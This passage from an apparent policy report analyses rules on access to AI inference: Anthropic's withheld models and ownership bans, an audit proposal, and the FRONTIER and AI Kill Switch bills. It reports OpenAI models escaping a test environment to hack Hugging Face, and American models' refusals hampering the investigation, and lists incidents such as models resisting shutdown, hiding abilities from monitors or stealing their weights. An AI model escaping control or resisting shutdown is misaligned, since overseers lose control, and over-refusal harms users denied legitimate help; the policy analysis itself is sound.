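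Anthropic said that Chinese law can make companies share data or help intelligence services, that a subsidiary might use Claude to build something for the military, and that such companies could copy Claude and compete with firms from the United States and its allies. The last reason is more commercial and geopolitical than safety-related. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the rule also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud companies, and that it would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

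Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions and reach Claude, according to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026). Anthropic increased its efforts to detect such workarounds. Alibaba then banned its employees from using Claude Code at work, after the tool drew scrutiny for code that could help identify users linked to China, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026). Osawa's *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* reported that a Beijing founder lost access to Claude Code soon after Anthropic introduced photo ID checks, but did not know whether the checks were the cause.

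*OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies confirmed in July 2026 that they supplied AI to Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic's rule can make Claude harder to copy, but it does much less to keep strong AI from Chinese companies while two of Anthropic's main competitors sell to them.

### Measuring a withheld model

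Besanson's model of foreclosure includes an extension for suppliers that sell one model widely and keep a better one for selected customers. It uses two measures. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the two models:

τ = (ability of the withheld model − ability of the public model) / ability of the withheld model

If the withheld model scores 80 on a test and the public one scores 56, τ is 0.3. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the withheld model. For Mythos Preview and cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95, which gives a product of about 0.24 to 0.38. He suggests treating a product above 0.2 as a warning sign if the supplier hasn't explained the restriction properly.

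The figure for κ can't be right. Besanson assumes about 12 partners, and his paper also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers. Twelve partners would make κ about 0.99996, and even the 200 admitted by June would make it 0.9993. The product is still above 0.2, but κ defined this way barely changes when access widens. Counting only customers who need the ability or compete with the supplier would be more useful. If 400 security companies could use the model and 100 have it, κ is 0.75.

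The tier gap also depends heavily on the test. On harder tasks, the withheld model might score 50 and the public one 5, which makes τ 0.9. Besanson accepts this but argues that the direction of the incentive stays the same. His warning threshold depends on the size of the gap, though, so a supplier and a regulator would disagree over which test to use.

Besanson concludes that a supplier gains more from withholding a model as τ or κ rises. His proof counts the users that the supplier's own products win from excluded customers, but not the fees those customers would have paid for the better model. The conclusion is most plausible for a supplier with a competing product. He also argues that the advantage lasts as long as the supplier chooses to withhold the model, but a competitor can end it by building an equally good model, as Anthropic itself expected.

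Even a short restriction can have lasting effects. Suppose two security companies each have half of a market in which customers sign three-year contracts. For six months, one company has access to a model that is withheld from the other. A sixth of all contracts come up during that time, and the company with the model wins 70% of them. Its market share rises to about 53%, and it keeps those customers for up to three years, even though the other company has the same model after six months. The effect would be larger if the favoured company also used the time to build better products.

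This can happen when withholding the model is the right decision. Suppose general release would cause an expected $10 billion of damage. If a restriction prevents 30% of it and costs excluded users $1 billion, the public gains $2 billion. (Besanson's printed formula for this trade-off adds the damage that still occurs when it should subtract it.) A year later, with better safeguards and patched software, the restriction might prevent only $0.5 billion of damage. It would then do more harm than good, but if no competitor had caught up, the developer's advantage would be as large as before, and it would have little commercial reason to lift the restriction.

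### Telling safety from pretext

Besanson would require a supplier that withholds a model to publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, including competitors, and set out conditions for wider release. He judged in April that Anthropic had met all three. These requirements leave out whether the restriction works and who checks the supplier's claims. A fuller test has five parts:

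- Stated risk: the developer says what harm it fears and why this model makes that harm more likely.
- Criteria open to rivals: competitors can qualify on the same terms as anyone else.
- Evidence of effect: the restriction actually makes the harm less likely.
- Route to wider release: the developer says what would have to change, and widens access when it does.
- Outside review: someone other than the developer can examine the decision and correct it.

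| Restriction | Stated risk | Open to rivals | Evidence of effect | Route to wider release | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, April to October | Strong | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak |
| Anthropic's cyber tiers since October | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Daybreak | Strong | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| OpenAI's 2024 country block | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
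| Anthropic's ownership rule | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

The stated risk behind Glasswing is well supported because outsiders could examine the patched flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who created the data-transfer program cURL, called the announcement an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to Gizmodo's *Daybreak, OpenAI's Answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Has Arrived*, but a restriction can be justified even if it is also good publicity. The 10,000 flaws are partial evidence that the restriction helped defenders, though Anthropic admits that checking and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. The number of flaws that developers fixed before attackers had comparable models would be better evidence.

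Outside review is the weakest part of both programmes. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work. The US government helps to choose members of Anthropic's top tier, and Constantin relayed CNBC's report in July that both companies' partner lists needed government approval. But vetting applicants doesn't check whether the restriction is necessary, and the government has its own political interests. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds on which the company may refuse applicants, including the risk that a government could compel them to give it access. It also takes a more cautious approach to organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes the new decision too.

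The ownership rule fails mostly because an excluded company can qualify only by changing its owner. Anthropic gave up sales under the rule, which suggests that it wasn't acting only for profit, but giving up sales can also be a sign of wanting to hurt a rival, as in *Aspen*. Anthropic also mentioned foreign competitors, which makes its motive even more mixed. A narrower rule could bar excluded companies from the most dangerous models and still let them buy ordinary ones.

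### Two hard cases

An imaginary developer has a biology model that can design both vaccines and dangerous viruses. The developer sells access only to accredited laboratories and stores their prompts for two years. It runs its own drug business, which has used the model from the start. Outside experts agree that general release would be dangerous. Competing drug companies can apply on the published terms, but they would have to show the developer which diseases and molecules they are working on.

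The restriction on the public passes the test, but the condition on competitors doesn't, because it requires them to give a rival something that no commercial company would want to share. An independent body could store and screen the prompts, and report only suspected misuse. The developer's own drug business should go through the same vetting. If the developer rejected an equally safe arrangement, that would be good evidence that it wanted to keep competitors out.

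In the other imaginary case, a developer cuts off a coding tool that competes with its own. The developer says the tool's owner is copying its model, and points to 40 million requests in a month. The owner replies that its 500,000 users sent an average of 80 requests each. Both figures are correct, so the volume isn't evidence of copying. An auditor would have to check whether the requests came from many programmers working on their own projects, or varied systematically in the way that someone collecting training data would want.

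Only the two companies have those records, and each has a reason to show them selectively. The developer could limit usage for two weeks while an auditor confidentially examined a sample of them, and apply the same limit to customers that don't compete with it. That would slow any copying without destroying the tool's business. If the auditor found copying, the developer would have good grounds to end the contract. But it would still have to show a danger to the public before calling the decision a safety measure, because a copy with the same safeguards would mainly hurt the developer's sales.

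## Access rules compared

Rules on access to inference have two conflicting aims. One is contestability, the ability of new or smaller competitors to challenge established ones, which suffers when suppliers can turn customers away for commercial reasons. The other is blocking dangerous uses, which requires suppliers to be able to turn customers away quickly, often before misuse has been proved. A duty to serve everyone would extend to attackers, but a supplier free to refuse anyone could exclude a rival by claiming it is dangerous.

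Refusing too much also does harm. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Five senators wrote in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) that Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American models' refusals made them of little use.

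Quick review reduces the conflict between stopping attackers and protecting innocent customers. Suppose a supplier flags 1,000 accounts a month and 100 of them belong to attackers. If the supplier must prove its case before closing an account, and this takes ten days, every attacker gets ten more days of access. If it can suspend all 1,000 at once and an independent reviewer decides within two days, the attackers get no extra time and 900 innocent customers each lose up to two days of access. If the review takes two months, a wrongful suspension could ruin a small company.

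Four imaginary cases bring out how the proposed rules differ:

- A coding tool loses access to a model whose developer sells a competing tool.
- A supplier suspects a customer of planning to hack a power company.
- A French hospital loses the model that summarises its patients' records, because an American order bars foreign users.
- A developer finishes a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus.

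### Neutral Inference

Besanson and Celani's proposal, Neutral Inference, would bind only suppliers that a regulator had found to be gatekeepers in practice. It originally had three duties, and Besanson added a fourth, on tiers, in April 2026.

- Equal quality of service: the supplier can't give its own applications materially better speed, reliability or limits than it gives similar outside customers. It can still treat customers differently to prevent abuse, to comply with regulations or to honour volume contracts.
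- Routing records: when the supplier's assistant picks a tool for a user, the supplier records which tools were eligible, which one the assistant picked and whether a business relationship affected the choice. It can't systematically favour its own services over better ones. The records don't have to include the model's reasoning.
- FRAND terms: similar buyers get similar terms. The supplier can't charge rivals more than other customers, or punish customers who also buy elsewhere.
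- Justified tiers: a supplier that reserves a model for selected customers publishes its reasons in advance, admits everyone with a comparable need, and regularly reviews published conditions for wider release.

Regulators would audit the supplier periodically, impose interim measures if they found discrimination, and base fines on its inference revenue. American antitrust agencies enforce existing law and don't write duties like these, so Congress would have to create them.

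In Besanson's version, a supplier has these duties only if four conditions all hold. The first three are that its customers' products depend heavily on its inference, that it competes with those customers in several product categories, and that switching is costly. Each of these must score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The fourth is evidence of discrimination, either a measured gap in quality of service above 0.1 or a score above 0.2 for tier gap multiplied by partner exclusivity that the supplier hasn't properly explained.

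Besanson concludes that Google and OpenAI meet all four conditions, but his evidence doesn't support this. Nobody has measured a gap for either company, and the gaps he calculates don't follow from his formula. His figures for tier gap and exclusivity multiply to only 0.03 for Google and 0.04 for OpenAI.

The February paper's triggers are more practical because a regulator could check them before anyone proved discrimination. They are high switching costs across a meaningful set of products, a lasting advantage over close substitutes, and expansion into major applications that compete with customers. But few suppliers would meet them either, because the leading closed models are so close in quality. Anthropic might have qualified in cybersecurity in the spring of 2026, when no other company sold an equivalent of Mythos Preview.

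The duty to offer FRAND terms would also lead to arguments about which customers are similar. Cursor, for example, has a new owner that trains competing models. If a regulator decides that such a customer isn't similar to others, the supplier can refuse to sell to its strongest rivals. If the regulator decides that it is similar, the supplier has to sell to a company that might copy its model.

Besanson would tolerate a difference of 10% to 15% in favor of a supplier's own products, because a supplier that could never serve them better would have less reason to invest in computing power. He suggests that range but doesn't derive it.

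### What the audit can detect

Besanson and Celani propose an audit that flags a difference of more than 15% over seven days in delay or refusals between a supplier's own application and its API. An honest supplier can exceed that limit through good engineering alone.

Suppose 95% of requests finish within 4.0 seconds in the supplier's coding tool and within 4.8 seconds through the API, which is 20% longer. The auditor traces 0.15 seconds of the gap to the longer route that outside requests travel. Another 0.35 seconds comes from the coding tool's cache of earlier results, which saves the model from processing the same code twice. The remaining 0.3 seconds is 7.5% of the coding tool's 4.0 seconds, well within the limit.

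But the supplier built that store only for its own tool. If it could have offered the same store to outsiders at a reasonable price and didn't, that is favouritism, even if the store is good engineering. To judge this, the auditor would need to know what it would cost to open the store to customers, which latency measurements don't show.

Comparing outside customers with each other avoids much of the problem. Suppose a rival coding tool waits 5.6 seconds, and a legal research company with the same contract waits 4.8 seconds for the same requests. Both use the API, so the supplier's own engineering can't explain the 17% difference. This test detects a supplier that singles out its rivals, but not one that slows the whole API so that its own tool looks better. An auditor with months of records could check for that by seeing whether the API had slowed while the tool had not.

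The 15% threshold for refusals needs rewriting. If it means a relative difference, a supplier that refuses 0.20% of requests from its own tool and 0.24% from the API would exceed it, because by this measure the difference is 20%. That gap is only four requests in 10,000, and an auditor would have to send about 110,000 requests through each channel to distinguish it from chance. If the threshold means percentage points, a supplier could refuse 1% of its own requests and 15% of everyone else's without being flagged.

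Chip shortages will also trigger flags. If an honest supplier has a 2% chance of exceeding the limit in any week, and the weeks are independent, it has a 65% chance of exceeding it at least once in a year. A flag should therefore lead to an inquiry before any fine.

An auditor that measured only delay and refusals would also miss an important way to cheat. A supplier could answer rivals' requests with a smaller or less thorough version of the model, which would probably reply faster. To detect this, the auditor would have to score the answers to a regularly changed set of test questions. The supplier could also recognise the auditor's accounts and serve them well, particularly now that suppliers check identities, so the auditor should rely partly on rivals' own records.

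### A duty to serve all comers

Railways and telephone companies have traditionally been common carriers, which must serve anyone who asks and pays a reasonable price. Besanson cites Narechania and Tutt (2024) as advocates of treating large AI models similarly. A supplier of inference would publish its prices and limits and could close an account only for reasons the law allowed.

This duty would protect the coding tool most reliably, because the tool wouldn't have to prove that the supplier was dominant or wanted to hurt it. The duty would also bind suppliers that sell no applications. Zapata Sevilla's objection that forced sharing discourages investment applies strongly here, because the duty doesn't depend on any abuse.

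Shortages would be difficult to manage. If customers want 30% more inference than a supplier can produce, equal treatment gives every customer, including a hospital, about 77% of what it asked for. A regulator could put hospitals first, but then it would be deciding who gets scarce inference.

A duty to serve all comers can extend to dangerous goods. American railways must carry chlorine gas for shippers who ask, even though they would rather not, and federal rules govern how they handle it. If inference suppliers had the same duty, they would need similar rules on suspected attackers and dangerous models. A government would have to write those rules, so the power to refuse service would pass from the supplier to officials.

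### Portability and notice

A portability rule would require suppliers to accept requests in a common format and let customers take their logs, saved instructions and conversation history elsewhere. It would restrain suppliers only slightly. Besanson observes that routing software such as LiteLLM already makes it easier to use several suppliers, and that a supplier gains less from squeezing rivals that can easily leave. The market therefore provides some of the rule's benefits without a law. A mandatory format could also delay new features until the standard changed.

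Testing costs more than rewriting connections. The company would pay up to $22 million to avoid being cut off, because it would lose $1 million a day for 20 days and spend $2 million on moving. If rewriting its connections takes two of those days and testing takes the rest, a common format reduces the supplier's leverage to about $20 million. If the supplier has to keep serving the company for 20 days after giving notice, the leverage falls to $2 million.

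A duty to give notice is therefore much more useful than a common format. The duty would need an exception for suspected attackers, and a supplier could misuse that exception, so a customer should be able to ask for an independent decision within days. Notice also doesn't help a customer that needs a model with no substitute.

### Separating models from applications

Lina Khan, who later headed the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) for barring dominant platforms from competing with the businesses that depend on them. Congress applied the same idea to railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that mined coal could deny wagons to other mines.

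Applied to inference, the rule would make Anthropic sell off Claude Code and OpenAI sell off ChatGPT. By Besanson's figures, ChatGPT brings in about 66% of OpenAI's revenue. He considers separation a last resort because, although it removes the motive for discrimination, it destroys the savings from developing models and applications together. Regulators would also have trouble drawing the line between models and applications, since suppliers increasingly build abilities like searching the web and writing code into the model itself.

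Separation would probably not have prevented the disputes over Windsurf and Cursor, because in both cases the supplier said it was concerned about a competing model developer buying the tool.

### Public models and computing

A government can also own computing power or a model and let others use it. Apertus, an open model from Swiss universities, is one example. Another is a pilot led by the US National Science Foundation, which has lent computing power to academic researchers since 2024. A public service indirectly limits what private suppliers can extract, because a customer won't give up much more to keep its access than it would lose by switching to the public service.

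A small service could cover essential users. DeepSeek's whole service used about 1,800 chips in early 2025. At roughly $30,000 each, that many chips would cost about $54 million, before buildings and electricity. A service of that size could keep hospitals running on an older or open-weight model during a cut-off, provided they had already tested it.

A government that runs a public service could also exclude a newspaper or campaign it dislikes, just as a company could, and officials would face political pressure over every controversial user. Davidson and colleagues' warning about merging the main developers into one national project is relevant to a public service that replaces private suppliers, but much less so to one that competes with them.

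### Support for open-weight models

Governments can fund open-weight models, buy them or exempt them from rules. The House committee chairs who criticised American companies' use of Chinese models want more American ones. Kristian Stout makes a related argument for spreading useful capability widely. His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), published by the International Center for Law & Economics, which is generally sceptical of regulation, warns against concentrating capability "in a few government-blessed intermediaries" but doesn't argue for publishing every model's weights.

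Open weights protect the coding tool and the hospital from suppliers and governments, if they can accept a model some months behind and have somewhere to run it. The suspected attacker gets the same protection, since no developer can cut it off and a cloud host would rarely know what the attacker was doing.

Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, wants any evaluation of open-weight models to happen before publication, whereas the White House framework reportedly exempts them. A government could also give customers another fallback by paying a closed developer to publish the weights of an older model. Publication would add little danger once open-weight models with the same abilities already exist.

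### Limits on government orders

Duties on suppliers can't help the French hospital, because a supplier has to obey its government. According to Maldonado, British lawmakers noted that hospitals were using Fable 5 when the American order of 12 June took it offline. Most proposals since then would let the government stop a dangerous model, but only under rules set in advance.

A statute would settle who has that power. In August, the five senators asked the administration to name the legal authority for each restriction, the officials responsible and the criteria for lifting it. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) describes how voluntary federal guidance on cybersecurity became compulsory for government agencies within a few years. But a draft law to make President Obama's voluntary privacy principles binding found no sponsor in 2015. According to Liu,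 this was because the government could enforce the cybersecurity guidance through its budgets and contracts but had no similar leverage over companies like Facebook. It does have such leverage over AI developers that want its business.

Published criteria would let developers know beforehand whether a rule covers their model. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have long stated how strong encryption must be for the rules to apply, while the government has kept its testing methods classified. Officials could similarly list the hacking abilities that trigger a review. De Mooy thinks a threshold based on computing power works only as an initial screen, because developers can add abilities after training with little extra computation.

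Maldonado would have the government handle jailbreaks the way the software industry handles security flaws. The government would tell the developer about a jailbreak in confidence, give it a set time to fix its safeguards, check the fix, and restrict the model only if the fix failed. Anthropic took less than three weeks to produce a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique. Under this procedure, the model would have stayed on sale in the meantime, so the procedure suits a jailbreak that few people know about, but not one that is spreading and could cause a disaster. Maldonado makes an exception for a credible risk of catastrophe.

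Maldonado would also require the government to show that open-weight or foreign models don't already have the capability it fears. Stout argues that models improve gradually at finding software flaws, so one might object that no single release would ever add enough to justify restricting it. Maldonado's test largely avoids this problem because it compares the new model with open-weight models that are months behind, rather than with the previous closed release.

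De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the developer can release its model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Under this rule, a dangerous model could go on sale before short-staffed reviewers finish testing it. But without a deadline, the developer bears the whole cost of official delay. Dean Ball argues that a frontier model earns its money in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison, 2026).

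### The pending bills

Two bills that appeared in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would regulate shutdowns directly. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are the lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists as pending in committee. This report takes its terms from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act, and its terms come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

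| | Order of June 2026 | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undisclosed national security concern | Finding of an imminent catastrophic risk | A defined incident has occurred |
| Warning to developer | None | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent | None required |
| Duration | Until the department lifted it | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | No limit |
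| Challenge | Ordinary lawsuit | Fast hearing where the government must justify the order, then the courts | Petition within 48 hours, then an appeals court |
| Warning to users | None | None in the sponsors' summary | Developer must notify them where practicable |

The FRONTIER Act comes closer to the proposed safeguards. Each order would have to include the reasons for it and the conditions for ending it, and the commerce secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those conditions. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The harm must come from a model that helps make certain weapons in ways not publicly available, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control.

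The June order would probably have failed that test if Anthropic was right that other models could find the same flaws. But the bill's process is mandatory only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter relied on export law, so officials might be able to reissue it by giving a different reason. To prevent that, Congress would have to apply the bill's safeguards to export orders that restrict access to a model.

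The time limits are also long. A provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days in total. That is longer than the shortest estimate of open-weight models' lag, so a developer could lose its whole lead over them before officials had to make a new finding.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, makes the opposite objection, that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report require no actual harm, whereas an emergency order requires an imminent catastrophe. Developers would have to report a model caught stealing its own weights, but officials could restrict it only if they also found that such a catastrophe was imminent. AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, according to a statement carried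 by Capitol Releases.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives the Department of Homeland Security a new power and leaves the Commerce Department's existing powers in place. Covered incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from monitors, pursuing goals nobody intended, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage through unintended behaviour. The bill doesn't clearly cover a criminal using a jailbreak to misuse a model, which was the concern behind the June order.

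The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the attack, and the government could reply that testing ended when the models escaped.

A developer under an order can petition the department, but the order stays in force and the department can reject the petition by not answering within five days. The bill treats users better. Orders must be proportionate and can suspend a single account, and the department must consider ways to move critical operations to a backup system or an earlier model.

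In September the Senate was working on a broader bill. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators also wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

Ball would regulate developers instead of individual models. According to SmarterX, he wants government-certified auditors to check each developer against its own published safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development to hire a licensed verifier, who would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this approach, each new model doesn't need separate approval. But an auditor paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient, so the bill provides for yearly reports on whether the auditors are independent.

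Officials can avoid all these safeguards by making an informal request instead of issuing an order, as they did with GPT-5.6. A developer that agrees to a request has no order to appeal. The senators asked how the administration records the model changes it requests informally, especially when a company fears an export control if it refuses. Congress could require officials to put such requests in writing and publish their existence and duration, even if the technical reasons stay secret.

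### The four cases

| Rule | Coding tool refused by a rival | Suspected attacker | Foreign hospital cut off by an order | Model that could help make a virus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | Usually no remedy | Supplier can block at once | No remedy | Supplier decides alone |
| Neutral Inference | Helps if the supplier is a designated gatekeeper | Supplier can block to prevent abuse | No help | Supplier can restrict it if it gives reasons and admits qualified rivals |
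| Common carriage | Supplier must serve it | Blocking needs a legal exception | No help, since the order overrides the duty | Restriction needs a legal exception |
| Portability and notice | Time to move | No notice, but a quick review | Easier to move, but no notice | No effect |
| Separation | Removes one motive for refusing | No effect | No help | Supplier can restrict it and gains less by doing so |
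| Public models | Fallback, probably a weaker model | Public operator needs its own checks | Works if its own government runs the service | Public body could control access |
| Open-weight support | Fallback some months behind | Hard or impossible to block | Works if installed beforehand | Nobody can recall it |
| Limits on government orders | No help | Government can still act | Narrower, shorter orders, and possibly an exemption | Government can block it, with reasons and an appeal |

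The hospital needs protection from its supplier's government, and an appeal would come too late even if foreign users had one. An exemption agreed in advance would work better. The United States could agree a list of exempt allied hospitals and power companies before the next emergency. Anthropic could evidently enforce such a list, as it did for Mythos 5 in June. The hospital could also keep a tested open-weight model in case the list failed.

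It is easier to protect the coding tool's access while still blocking the attacker. Rules could require suppliers to give at least 30 days' notice before closing an account for ordinary reasons, but let them suspend it immediately when they suspect danger. An independent reviewer would then rule on the suspension within two days. Neither the notice nor the review would require a finding that the supplier is dominant, which most claims for access would fail to establish today.

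The reviewer would have to read customers' prompts, which might contain patients' records or a rival's product plans. It should therefore be independent of both the supplier and the officials who issue shutdown orders, and should delete what it reads after each decision. If each case took three hours, 1,000 flagged accounts a month would require about 20 full-time reviewers. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue could pay for them, but a small host of open-weight models might not be able to, so a law would have to exempt small suppliers or let them share reviewers.
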